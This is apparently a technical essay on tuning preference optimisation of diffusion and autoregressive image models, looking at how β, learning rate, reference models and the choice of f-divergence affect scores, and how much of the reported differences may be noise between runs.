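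With T = 1,000 and the weights given earlier, a published β of 2,000 corresponds to an original β of 4 at the last step of generation and 400 in the middle. The stepwise method's β of 10, spread over 20 sampling steps, corresponds to an original β of 0.5, but this conversion is only formal because the stepwise preferences apply to single steps rather than finished images.

Whether the code sums or averages the squared errors matters even more. The printed formulas sum over all 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent, and so does the pseudocode for DMPO. But *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* plots denoising errors of less than about 1 for the same model, which must be averages. If a run used averages, its setting of 2,000 corresponds to an original β between 0.0002 and 0.02. Averaging also reverses the order of some settings. A Stable Diffusion XL latent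 normally holds 65,536 numbers, so a setting of 5,000 on that model multiplies the summed error by 0.076, while 2,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 multiplies it by 0.122.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 requires another conversion because it predicts a velocity. At noise level t, which ranges from 0 to 1, the error in the implied noise is (1 − t) times the error in the velocity. The squared velocity error is therefore 4 times the squared noise error at t = 0.5 and 100 times at t = 0.9. A loss computed from velocities needs a smaller β to produce the same margin, which may explain part of the drop in β to 100.

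A smaller β does not always mean a weaker penalty, even between two variants of the same loss. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues use a β of 500 in their geometry-aware method, APO, compared with 2,000 in ordinary Diffusion-DPO, and describe this as weaker regularisation. But APO also multiplies the squared error in each direction by 1 + 0.8k², where k measures how sharply the reference model's prediction responds to small changes in its input. They find that k is between about 1 and 10 for most directions, which gives weights from 1.8 to 81. Multiplying these weights by 500 gives 900 to about 40,000, so the penalty in some directions can be stronger than in Diffusion-DPO.

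### The learning rate and the published sweeps

Wallace and colleagues set the learning rate to 2.048 × 10⁻⁸ × 2000/β, reasoning that the gradient is proportional to β. This would make sense for plain gradient descent, but they trained with AdamW and Adafactor, which divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying every gradient by a constant barely changes the updates. Under their rule, a run at β = 5,000 takes steps about 0.4 times as long as a run at β = 2,000, and it may end up closer to the reference model for that reason alone.

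With such optimisers, β matters only once training has made some progress. Every margin starts at zero, so h, the probability assigned to the wrong choice, starts at ½ whatever β is. The gradient fades only when β times the difference in errors reaches a few units. Two runs with very different values of β can follow nearly the same course if they stop before then.

The results in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* fit this account. Lowering β from 5,000 to 1,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced PickScore from 21.36 to 21.26 and ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.23. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ did much more damage, reducing PickScore to 19.75 and ImageReward to −0.39. Safe learning rates also differ between set-ups. DMPO's listed rate is 10⁻⁵.

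Wang and colleagues report a longer sweep for APO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts from the HPS v2 benchmark:

| β | PickScore | CLIPScore (× 100) | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 21.84 | 35.51 | 5.77 | 0.613 |
| 500 | 22.01 | 35.87 | 5.81 | 0.689 |
| 1,000 | 21.88 | 35.41 | 5.79 | 0.670 |
| 1,500 | 22.01 | 35.87 | 5.75 | 0.636 |

ImageReward and aesthetics peak at 500, but PickScore dips at 1,000 and then returns to its earlier value. A real optimum is unlikely to produce that pattern, so PickScore differences of about 0.14 may just be noise between runs. If the sweep followed the paper's learning-rate rule, the learning rate also fell fivefold from the first row to the last. Even so, PickScore varies by only 0.18 across the sweep, compared with a gain of almost 1 over the untrained model.

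Wallace and colleagues likewise found good performance with β from 2,000 to 5,000, and DMPO's PickScore rises and then falls as β grows. These results suggest that performance varies little across a broad range of β, at least when training is fairly short, so any differences found in a narrow search around someone else's value would mostly be noise.

### A procedure for tuning

The same β can constrain a model more under one divergence than under another, so a fair comparison needs a separate sweep of β for each divergence and a shared measure of how far each model has moved from the reference model.

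1. Fix the reference model, the preference pairs, the training length, the sampler, the guidance scale and the test prompts.
2. For each divergence, try values of β a factor of about 3 apart. Continue until the model hardly moves at one end and visibly deteriorates at the other. Because of the f″(1) factor, the grid for JS should start at twice the values for reverse KL.
3. Keep the learning rate constant within a sweep, then repeat the sweep at a second rate.
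4. At several checkpoints in every run, measure the distance from the reference and score images for the test prompts.
5. Plot score against distance, with one curve for each divergence, and compare the curves at equal distance as well as at their peaks.

The plot should include intermediate checkpoints because stopping early can have much the same effect as a stronger penalty, as Gao and colleagues found for text. If the points for two divergences fall on one curve, the choice of f has changed only how far the model moves from the reference model. If one curve is higher over a wide range, and the gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs, that is evidence that the shape of the penalty matters.

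The natural measure of distance is the path KL along the trained model's own samples. A substitute that takes less compute is the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions on a fixed set of noised images. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* monitors a quantity that takes even less compute, the rise in denoising error on preferred images, and calls it an approximate KL divergence. This quantity is useful as a warning, but not as the horizontal axis of this plot, because it turns negative when a model gets better at denoising those images.

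Plotting the three-image example changes the comparison between JS and reverse KL. At β = 1, JS had the higher average reward, 1.75 to 1.35. At β = 2, the JS optimum has a reward of 1.382 and a reverse KL of 0.360 from the reference. The reverse KL optimum at that same distance has a reward of 1.387, so JS trails by 0.005 there, despite its apparent advantage of 0.40 at β = 1.

That deficit follows from the definition of the reverse KL optimum, which has the highest average reward of any model at its reverse KL distance from the reference model. No other penalty can do better on these axes if the vertical axis shows the reward in the objective and training reaches the optimum. The vertical axis should therefore also show scores that training did not use, along with a measure of diversity. It also helps to plot the results again against forward KL, estimated by comparing the trained and reference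 networks on the reference model's images.

### When the reference is far from the data

Even a well-tuned β can't help much if the reference model is the obstacle. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, call this problem "reference mismatch". Suppose people prefer pixel art to photographs, but the reference model assigns the pixel-art image a probability a million times lower than the photograph's. If training narrows that gap to a thousand times, the relative odds of the pixel-art image have risen a thousandfold. At an original β of 1, the loss on this pair is then only about 0.001, even though the model still draws photographs.

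Every margin starts at zero, so training initially pushes just as hard whichever image the reference favours. This makes their claim about the opposite case, that training has little to add when the reference already favours the winner, less convincing.

The first case follows from the KL penalty, since its target starts from the reference's odds. The obvious remedy is a smaller β. Hong and colleagues trained Diffusion-DPO on cartoon images with β at 50, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, and the cartoon style stayed faint at every setting. They take this as evidence against the reference, but stopping the runs before β began to matter would produce much the same result. Training longer or with a higher learning rate would distinguish the two explanations.

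Their own method, Margin-aware Preference Optimization (MaPO), has no reference model. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, the later conference version, give the loss as

L = e_w − (1/β) log σ( φ(e_w) − φ(e_l) ), with φ(z) = (z / (e^z − 1))^β

where e_w and e_l are the trained model's average denoising errors on the winner and the loser. The first term is ordinary supervised training on winners. The second rewards the model for denoising the winner better than the loser, with scores φ that always lie between 0 and 1. The β here is an exponent and has nothing to do with penalty strength. In the 2024 version, the exponent was 1, the score gap was multiplied by T = 1,000, and β = 0.05 was the weight of the preference term.

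When errors are small, the gradient of the MaPO loss lowers the winner's error with weight 1 + hφ(e_w)/2 and raises the loser's with weight hφ(e_l)/2. Since h can't exceed 0.73, the loser's weight is at most about 0.37, whereas Diffusion-DPO weights both images equally. A large β shrinks the loser's weight further. At β = 128, the lowest value in an illustrated personalisation test, an error of 0.1 gives φ ≈ 0.0016, so the training is almost entirely supervised. MaPO therefore keeps the model close to the winners, while a KL penalty would keep it close to its starting point.

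For their first tests, Hong and colleagues generated 1,000 image pairs per task with Stable Diffusion XL. They added a phrase such as "Pixel art style image" to the prompts for the preferred images and "Realistic 8k image" to the prompts for the rejected ones. GPT-4o judged the trained models on 100 new prompts. MaPO beat both Diffusion-DPO and supervised training in more than 73% of cases for cartoons and in nearly all cases for pixel art. On a separate safety task, where the rejected images were sexual, MaPO won 87% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO.

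The 2026 version measures mismatch by using the DINOv2 network to turn the model's images and the training images into feature vectors, then comparing them. Both the mismatch and MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO were smallest for cultural representation, larger for safety and largest for cartoon style. Three tasks are few for a correlation, and they also differ in other ways.

The mismatch was greatest in personalisation, where the model learns a particular object from a few photographs. Hong and colleagues compared MaPO on this task with Direct Consistency Optimization, a specialised method that keeps a reference model. MaPO scored 89.5 for similarity to the object and 73.6 for match with the prompt, against 89.1 and 70.5 for the specialised method. If the reference were the main obstacle, one would expect a wider gap here. MaPO also differs from Diffusion-DPO in its supervised term and its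 bounded scores, so none of these tests isolates the effect of removing the reference. Diffusion-DPO with the same supervised term would be a better comparison.

With ordinary preference data, the results are mixed. On a public site where users vote between images, MaPO ranked 7th of 25 models, with Stable Diffusion XL in 18th place and Diffusion-DPO in 20th. Automatic scores are less favourable. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* includes an outside test of the released models, on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

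| Model | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIPScore (× 100) | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 22.03 | 26.61 | 36.09 | 5.99 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.56 | 27.09 | 37.22 | 5.99 | 0.76 |
| MaPO | 22.13 | 26.82 | 36.15 | 6.12 | 0.62 |

On two other sets of prompts, MaPO again makes more attractive pictures but gains much less than Diffusion-DPO on the scores that take the prompt into account.

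### Moving the reference during training

A less drastic option is to keep a reference but update it during training. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, the trained model replaces the reference every 16, 32 or 64 steps. Once the reference's approximate divergence from the original model passes a threshold (0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.002 for Stable Diffusion XL), the reference stays fixed.

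Each update resets the density ratios to 1 and the margins to zero, so the gradient regains its full strength. Under reverse KL, the long-run effect is easy to work out. If every round of training reached its optimum, K rounds would give

p_K ∝ p_ref · exp(Kr/β)

which is the target for the original reference with β divided by K. Updating the reference is then a way to weaken the penalty. A few dozen steps won't reach an optimum, however, so real runs need not match this formula.

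These are the scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Pick-a-Pic test prompts:

| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, β = 5,000 | 21.36 | 27.19 | 5.53 | 0.32 |
| β = 1,000 | 21.26 | 27.16 | 5.55 | 0.23 |
| Reference returns to the original at the threshold | 21.50 | 27.16 | 5.57 | 0.38 |
| Reference stops at the threshold | 21.88 | 27.63 | 5.70 | 0.58 |
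| The same, with more weight on noisy steps | 21.93 | 27.84 | 5.75 | 0.65 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from moving the reference. The extra weight on noisy steps adds little, and using it without the moving reference lowers PickScore to 21.10. On Stable Diffusion XL, the full method beat Diffusion-DPO in 68% of comparisons by PickScore but only 50% by CLIPScore.

In this experiment, moving the reference changed PickScore by 0.52, while a fivefold change in β changed it by 0.10 and a fivefold change in the learning rate changed it by 1.61. Switching divergences would have to change the score by well over 0.1 or 0.2 before tuning could be ruled out as the cause. The runs all used reverse KL, so they don't directly test whether the reference matters more than f. But updating the reference often keeps the density ratios near 1, where all smooth f-divergences differ only in strength,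 and so removes most of the benefit a different f could offer.

### Reasons to keep the reference fixed

The same experiments are also the best argument for keeping the reference fixed. Without the threshold, frequent updates made the denoising error grow until the model broke down, and PickScore fell sharply. The version that worked still uses the original model to set a hard limit on how far the reference can move. Resetting the reference to the original model at the threshold also avoided the breakdown, but lost most of the improvement.

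Higher scores also don't show that moving further from the original model is harmless. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* relies on reward models and similar automatic scores, which over-optimisation can inflate. Wang and colleagues found that, even with a fixed reference, Diffusion-DPO's FID rose and its images for a given prompt became less varied as training went on. Moving or removing the reference could make both problems worse, so anyone who does either should measure them.

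A fixed reference is close to essential for comparing divergences, because every penalty then measures distance from the same model. If the reference changes during training, two runs with different divergences soon have different references.

Keeping the reference model adds moderately to training time and memory. Hong and colleagues found that MaPO, which has no reference model, took 14.5% less training time and used 17.5% less peak memory (not counting the model itself) than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion XL. Training only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to frozen weights, avoids storing a second copy of the network, because switching the adapters off recovers the reference.

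If the data are far from the reference, one can also fine-tune the reference on the winners once, before preference training, and then freeze it. This helps only if the winners are better than what the model already produces. Wallace and colleagues found that supervised training on Pick-a-Pic winners improved Stable Diffusion 1.5, which then won 55.5% of comparisons with the original. Any amount of the same training made Stable Diffusion XL worse, because that model already produced better images than those in the dataset.

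## Testing whether the divergence made a difference

In the main published test of other penalties on a diffusion model, Sun and colleagues changed only f, keeping β and everything else fixed. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the stepwise method SPO under seven penalties: reverse KL, forward KL, JS and four members of the α-family. They trained for 10 epochs with β = 10, generated images for the 400 prompts in the HPS v2 test set and averaged six automatic scores. One of these, VQAScore, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

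| Penalty | CLIPScore | VQAScore | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.352 | 0.601 | 5.648 | 0.173 | 20.908 | 26.933 |
| Reverse KL | 0.363 | 0.654 | 5.812 | 0.619 | 21.621 | 27.801 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.360 | 0.641 | 5.827 | 0.561 | 21.528 | 27.848 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.361 | 0.651 | 5.755 | 0.622 | 21.569 | 27.762 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.358 | 0.630 | 5.769 | 0.491 | 21.357 | 27.712 |
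| α = 0.8 | 0.361 | 0.633 | 5.821 | 0.561 | 21.483 | 27.675 |
| Forward KL | 0.362 | 0.646 | 5.844 | 0.551 | 21.552 | 27.822 |
| JS | 0.361 | 0.647 | 5.884 | 0.631 | 21.635 | 27.850 |

JS has the highest average on all four measures of appeal and human preference, while reverse KL leads on CLIPScore and VQAScore, which measure how well the image matches the prompt. Sun and colleagues conclude that the divergence hardly affects text match but significantly affects human preference, though they report no significance test. They recommend JS as the first choice.

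Most of the leads are small compared with the effect of training. Training with reverse KL raised PickScore by 0.713, and using JS instead added another 0.014, or 2% of that gain. JS added 3% to the reverse KL gain on ImageReward, 6% on HPS v2 and 44% on aesthetics. The aesthetics improvement would be worth having if it is real.

### Uncertainty from the prompts

The paper gives a standard deviation with every average, which describes how much the score varies from prompt to prompt. For PickScore it is about 1.15. If we treat the two models' prompts as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

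√((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n is the number of prompts. For aesthetics this is √((0.514² + 0.514²) / 400) ≈ 0.036, so the JS lead of 0.072 is about two standard errors.

The preprint by Sun and colleagues evaluates the same models on a larger set of 4,832 prompts. The table gives JS minus reverse KL for both sets.

| Score | Gap, 400 prompts | Standard errors | Gap, 4,832 prompts | Standard errors |
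|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 0.072 | 2.0 | 0.067 | 6.3 |
| ImageReward | 0.012 | 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.6 |
| PickScore | 0.014 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 1.1 |
| HPS v2 | 0.049 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| CLIPScore | −0.002 | −0.6 | −0.001 | −0.9 |
| VQAScore | −0.007 | −0.4 | −0.003 | −0.6 |

Even the aesthetics result is weak on 400 prompts, because with six independent scores and no true differences, at least one gap would reach two standard errors about a quarter of the time. The larger set removes that doubt, showing that the JS model produces images that the aesthetics predictor rates higher. No other gap reaches two standard errors on either set. Results are similar on a third set of prompts, GenAI-Bench, except that α = 0.2 narrowly beats JS on HPS v2.

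These calculations waste information, because every model received the same prompts. Some prompts score high under any model, and subtracting the two models' scores prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. The variance of the difference becomes

s₁² + s₂² − 2 cov

where cov is the covariance between the two models' scores on the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally for this reason, as it costs nothing beyond keeping the individual scores. Sun and colleagues publish only averages and spreads, so nobody can do the subtraction from their tables.

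We can roughly estimate how much pairing would help. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), one trained image model generated images for the same 2,048 prompts with three random seeds, and its average PickScores were 23.002, 22.986 and 22.981. That spread implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 between images for the same prompt. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaves similarly, about four-fifths of the variance in PickScore comes from the prompts, and pairing would cut the standard error on 400 prompts from 0.081 to about 0.035. JS's PickScore lead would still be only 0.4 standard errors.

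Using the same starting noise for both models can further reduce random variation in the comparison. *Shiva-DiT* (2026) compared a sparse diffusion model with its dense counterpart on the same prompts and five shared seeds. The difference in CLIP score had a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, compared with the 0.04 to 0.10 expected from the variation within each model if the seeds were unrelated.

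How many prompts would it take to confirm the PickScore gap? *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out the usual calculation for model evaluations. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, with one image per prompt and no pairing, it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (s₁² + s₂²) / δ²

With δ = 0.014, PickScore requires about 106,000 prompts per model. ImageReward requires about 94,000, HPS v2 about 12,000 and aesthetics 800. Pairing might reduce the PickScore figure to 20,000, or to 2,000 prompts with ten images each, provided the same prompts are easy or hard for both models.

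Such a test is feasible with a small model, but it would take a lot of work to measure a gap that nobody would notice. PickScore is a Bradley-Terry rating, so the difference between two images' scores predicts how often people will choose one over the other. A difference of 0.014 means people should prefer the JS image 50.35% of the time. They should prefer the reverse KL model's image to the original model's 67% of the time.

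### Uncertainty from the training run

Sun and colleagues report only one model per penalty, so we don't know how much the results vary between training runs. Testing on more prompts would show more about these two models, but not whether JS would win again if both were retrained with new random seeds.

Their α-family gives a rough idea of it. The loss changes smoothly as α goes from 0 (reverse KL) to 1 (forward KL), and the penalty's strength near the reference stays the same throughout. One would expect the scores to change smoothly too. On the 4,832 prompts, PickScore instead goes

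21.682, 21.581, 21.611, 21.456, 21.555, 21.640

The dip at α = 0.6 also appears on the 400 prompts and on GenAI-Bench, so it comes from the trained network, not the choice of prompts. The six values scatter by about 0.06 around a fitted quadratic curve. If that scatter is variation between runs, two runs with equally good penalties would typically differ by 0.08, which is three times the JS lead on the same prompts.

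The same calculation for aesthetics gives a scatter of 0.021 and a typical difference of 0.029. The JS lead of 0.067 is 2.3 times the typical difference. Fitting a three-parameter curve to six points gives only a rough estimate of the scatter, so a ratio this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The aesthetics result is the only one in the table that is reasonable to follow up.

*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports direct measurements of run-to-run variation for a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model was trained to raise PickScore using two methods, with three seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.006 to 0.052, depending on the method and the checkpoint. With a standard deviation of 0.02, detecting a true gap of 0.014 between two penalties would take about 32 training runs per penalty.

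Ordinary choices within SPO also move the scores by more than the divergence does. Liang and colleagues varied the number of candidates that the method draws at each denoising step:

| Candidates per step | PickScore | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.37 | 5.714 | 0.324 |
| 4 | 21.43 | 5.887 | 0.171 |
| 8 | 21.19 | 5.605 | 0.420 |

Picking two of the usual four at random, instead of the best and the worst, lowered PickScore to 21.21. These are also single runs, so some of the differences may be noise, which is another reason to repeat them. The evaluation can also change the score. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) scored the released SPO model, without retraining it, on the same validation prompts and reported a PickScore of 21.22, compared with 21.43 in the original paper.

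Repeating the runs would not fix the problem that the penalties differ in strength at equal β. Near the reference, JS at β = 10 is about as strong as reverse KL at β = 5, so the most useful addition to the main table would be a reverse KL run at β = 5. If that run also gained on aesthetics and lost a little on text match, the weaker penalty would be enough to explain the JS results, without any effect from the shape of the divergence.

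### What the preference scores reward

JS wins on all four preference scores, but the scores overlap, so the wins are not four independent pieces of evidence. PickScore and HPS v2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the aesthetics predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's output as its input. An image can therefore score higher on all three because of how CLIP happens to represent it. ImageReward is more independent. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), it uses a different network, BLIP, and was trained on about 137,000 expert comparisons covering text match, fidelity and harmlessness. JS leads on ImageReward by 0.2 standard errors.

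PickScore is also too close to the training signal to serve as an independent measure. Liang and colleagues started SPO's preference model from PickScore and fine-tuned it on noisy versions of images from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. A higher PickScore after this training shows that the optimisation worked, but it is much weaker evidence that people would like the pictures, because errors in PickScore can pass into the preference model and from there into the images.

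*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that a single score for each image mixes many aspects of quality, and that a model can raise it through brightness, contrast, saturation or a fashionable style while ignoring details of the prompt. SPO may be especially prone to this because its candidates differ little in layout, so the preference model mostly compares surface detail. Liang and colleagues describe SPO as an aesthetic optimiser with limited benefit for how well images match the prompt. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) likewise finds that its signal favours texture, lighting and colour tone over meaning and layout.

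This may explain why only the aesthetics score changed. The training signal mostly concerns appearance, and a weaker penalty lets the model follow it further. Under a method with a different signal, such as Diffusion-DPO, the same change of divergence might affect a different score or none.

Human raters could settle some of this, but Sun and colleagues used none. Liang and colleagues used them to test a larger difference, between Stable Diffusion XL trained with SPO and with Diffusion-DPO. Ten people compared 300 pairs of images. SPO won 58.3% of the comparisons on visual appeal and 52.8% on general preference, and it led by 0.349 on the aesthetics score and 0.42 on PickScore. If the margin in visual appeal is proportional to the lead in aesthetics score, the JS lead of 0.072 would correspond to a win rate of 51.7%. Confirming that rate would take about 6,800 independent judgements. The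 proportion may differ between models, so this number is only a guide to the size of study needed.

Automatic judges can also disagree about the direction or size of an effect in ways that only people can resolve. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared one image from a model trained by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 from its base model, as chosen by a vision-language model. Human labels put the trained model 5.5 points ahead in accuracy, but each automatic judge favoured the side that had used a similar system. A judge based on object detection, much like the training reward, showed almost twice that gap, while a judge based on a vision-language model, much like the one that picked the images, showed no gap.

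### What the diversity measures capture

The argument for moving away from reverse KL was largely about diversity, so the diversity results matter as much as the preference scores. Sun and colleagues used eight measures of diversity. The table omits PSNR because it is a logarithmic version of RMSE and adds no information. Arrows show whether the researchers read higher or lower values as more diverse.

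| Penalty | CLIP similarity ↓ | LPIPS ↑ | RMSE ↑ | SSIM ↓ | FSIM ↓ | Entropy 1D ↑ | Entropy 2D ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7994 | 0.6306 | 0.0202 | 0.7344 | 0.2942 | 7.255 | 14.062 |
| Reverse KL | 0.8457 | 0.6092 | 0.0234 | 0.6660 | 0.3085 | 7.538 | 14.452 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.8431 | 0.6308 | 0.0249 | 0.6425 | 0.3028 | 7.488 | 14.362 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.8390 | 0.6208 | 0.0234 | 0.6726 | 0.3121 | 7.583 | 14.410 |
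| α = 0.6 | 0.8385 | 0.6387 | 0.0253 | 0.6321 | 0.3059 | 7.455 | 14.365 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.8416 | 0.6270 | 0.0236 | 0.6689 | 0.3071 | 7.539 | 14.301 |
| Forward KL | 0.8435 | 0.6202 | 0.0240 | 0.6573 | 0.3045 | 7.508 | 14.342 |
| JS | 0.8474 | 0.6204 | 0.0242 | 0.6508 | 0.3097 | 7.538 | 14.580 |

CLIP similarity compares two images by their CLIP vectors, which mostly reflect what a picture shows, so it is the closest of these measures to testing whether a model keeps drawing the same thing. LPIPS measures the distance between features inside an image-recognition network and responds to texture, colour and local structure. RMSE measures the difference between corresponding pixels. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and FSIM compares edges and gradients.

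Pixel differences are a poor guide to variety. Moving the same dog slightly to the left can produce a large RMSE. Higher contrast can too, because the difference between two unrelated images grows in proportion to contrast. RMSE rose by 16% between the original model and the reverse KL model, and a 16% increase in contrast would produce that rise by itself. CLIP similarity also rose, meaning that the subjects became more alike. Sun and colleagues interpret the two results as less variety in the main subject but richer detail and structure. The gain in detail and structure is hard to separate from a change in style.

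The two entropy columns do not measure variety across images at all. One-dimensional entropy is

−Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of an image's pixels that have grey level i. The two-dimensional version pairs each pixel's grey level with the average of its neighbours. Both describe a single picture. A model that draws the same dense forest every time gets a high entropy, and a model that draws a hundred different objects on plain white backgrounds gets a low one. The JS model's lead on two-dimensional entropy may mean busier images.

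On the remaining measures, JS and reverse KL are close. By CLIP similarity, JS is less diverse by about 0.3 standard errors, and the preprint reports both at 0.8448. By LPIPS, JS is more diverse by about 2.5 standard errors. Reverse KL has the lowest LPIPS of all seven trained models, as theory would suggest, but there would be a one-in-seven chance of that if the penalties made no difference and each run were a random draw.

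Of the trained models, the one with α = 0.6 is the most diverse by CLIP similarity, LPIPS, RMSE, PSNR and SSIM, and has the lowest ImageReward, PickScore, CLIPScore and VQAScore. Sun and colleagues present this as a trade-off between diversity and alignment. They may be right, but a run that learned less would give similar results, since the original model has the lowest CLIP similarity and the lowest preference scores of all. The models with α = 0.4 and 0.8 show the pattern less strongly, which again suggests that it comes from the individual run.

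Training raised CLIP similarity above the original model's by 0.039 to 0.048, depending on the penalty, so the penalties differed by at most 0.009. Changing f at β = 10 therefore prevents little of the loss of variety in SPO training.

Better measures need several images for each prompt. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts and averaged the distance over all 780 pairs per prompt. It also used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. The score ranges from 1 when all the images are identical to n when all n are completely different. Because it depends on the size of the set, every model must be scored on the same number of images.

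People do not necessarily judge diversity well without specific instructions. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues asked experts which of two sets of images was more diverse, using sets built so that the right answer was known. Without further instruction, the experts were right 30% of the time for sets of four images and 27% for sets of eight, no better than chance. Naming the attribute to compare, such as the material of a chair, raised accuracy to 82.5% and 53.3%, respectively. Having the experts count the attribute's distinct values before answering raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9%.

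The same researchers then tested the Vendi score against human judgements. When computed with a suitable image network, it agreed with people about 65% of the time, and 80% when the two models differed more. The difference between penalties is likely to be small, and the score is least reliable for small differences.

### The same comparison in autoregressive models

*Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* repeats the comparison in token-by-token image models. Its training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several images for a prompt and scores them with a reward model. Each image's advantage A is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens from images with positive advantages and lowers the others. The penalty enters by changing the advantage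 of each token to

A − η f′(w)

where w is the token's density ratio and η is the penalty strength.

The researchers trained two models, Janus-7B for 1,600 steps and LlamaGen for 900, using reverse KL, forward KL and JS as the divergence penalties. They used HPS v2.1 for the reward and tested each model on three sets of prompts.

| Model and prompts | ImageReward: reverse KL | Forward KL | JS | VQAScore: reverse KL | Forward KL | JS |
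|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus, DPG-Bench | 0.8152 | 0.8333 | 0.8371 | 0.8859 | 0.8849 | 0.8881 |
| Janus, GenAI-Bench | 1.0569 | 1.0407 | 1.0713 | 0.7325 | 0.7289 | 0.7308 |
| Janus, GenEval | 1.1237 | 1.1281 | 1.1272 | 0.8579 | 0.8548 | 0.8582 |
| LlamaGen, DPG-Bench | −0.8221 | −0.9455 | −0.8037 | 0.6203 | 0.6257 | 0.6312 |
| LlamaGen, GenAI-Bench | 0.4788 | 0.4538 | 0.4749 | 0.6302 | 0.6295 | 0.6245 |
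| LlamaGen, GenEval | 0.1360 | 0.1487 | 0.1580 | 0.6582 | 0.6619 | 0.6692 |

Including CLIPScore and HPS v2.1, JS beats reverse KL in 17 of 24 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 17 wins in 24 independent trials, because the scores come from only two pairs of trained models and wins tend to occur together. For LlamaGen, for example, JS is higher on all four scores on DPG-Bench and lower on all four on GenAI-Bench. HPS v2.1 is also the training reward, so it isn't an independent measure of improvement.

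The paper reports neither spreads nor repeated runs. GenEval has 553 prompts, so with one image per prompt, the standard error of an unpaired difference is about 0.06 if ImageReward varies between prompts as much as it did for Stable Diffusion 1.5. JS leads reverse KL on GenEval by only 0.004 and 0.022.

On diversity, the results go against the usual case for replacing reverse KL:

| Model and prompts | CLIP similarity ↓: reverse KL | Forward KL | JS | LPIPS ↑: reverse KL | Forward KL | JS |
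|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus, DPG-Bench | 0.9015 | 0.9039 | 0.9031 | 0.4751 | 0.4760 | 0.4724 |
| Janus, GenAI-Bench | 0.9074 | 0.9066 | 0.9078 | 0.4173 | 0.4185 | 0.4195 |
| Janus, GenEval | 0.9154 | 0.9179 | 0.9192 | 0.4178 | 0.4093 | 0.4130 |
| LlamaGen, DPG-Bench | 0.7782 | 0.7833 | 0.7906 | 0.5594 | 0.5275 | 0.5443 |
| LlamaGen, GenAI-Bench | 0.8438 | 0.8417 | 0.8418 | 0.5683 | 0.5584 | 0.5601 |
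| LlamaGen, GenEval | 0.8175 | 0.8160 | 0.8254 | 0.5623 | 0.5522 | 0.5509 |

Training with JS gives less diverse images than training with reverse KL in five of six rows by CLIP similarity, and in five of six by LPIPS. The LPIPS result is the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion. The paper's claim that JS keeps a favourable balance relies heavily on entropy, which describes single images rather than the variety among them. JS has the highest entropy in seven of twelve entries, but one of the entropy figures looks like a copying error, since LlamaGen with JS has the same two-dimensional entropy, 12.7302, on both GenAI-Bench and GenEval.

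The implementation uses the raw f′, which at w = 1 equals 1 for reverse KL, −1 for forward KL and 0 for JS. Reverse KL therefore lowers every advantage by η even when the model has not changed, and forward KL raises every advantage by η. The paper presents the lack of this offset as a strength of JS. But adding a constant to f′ does not change the divergence, so using log w for reverse KL and 1 − 1/w for forward KL removes the offset.

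The offset has no effect on the average gradient when samples are fresh, but it can still add noise, and it may not cancel when samples are reused for several updates. Once the penalties are centred, JS is the weakest of the three at both w = 2 and w = 0.5, as in the diffusion experiment, rather than a compromise between two extremes. At w = 2 the terms are 0.69 for reverse KL, 0.50 for forward KL and 0.29 for JS. At w = 0.5 they are −0.69, −1.00 and −0.41.

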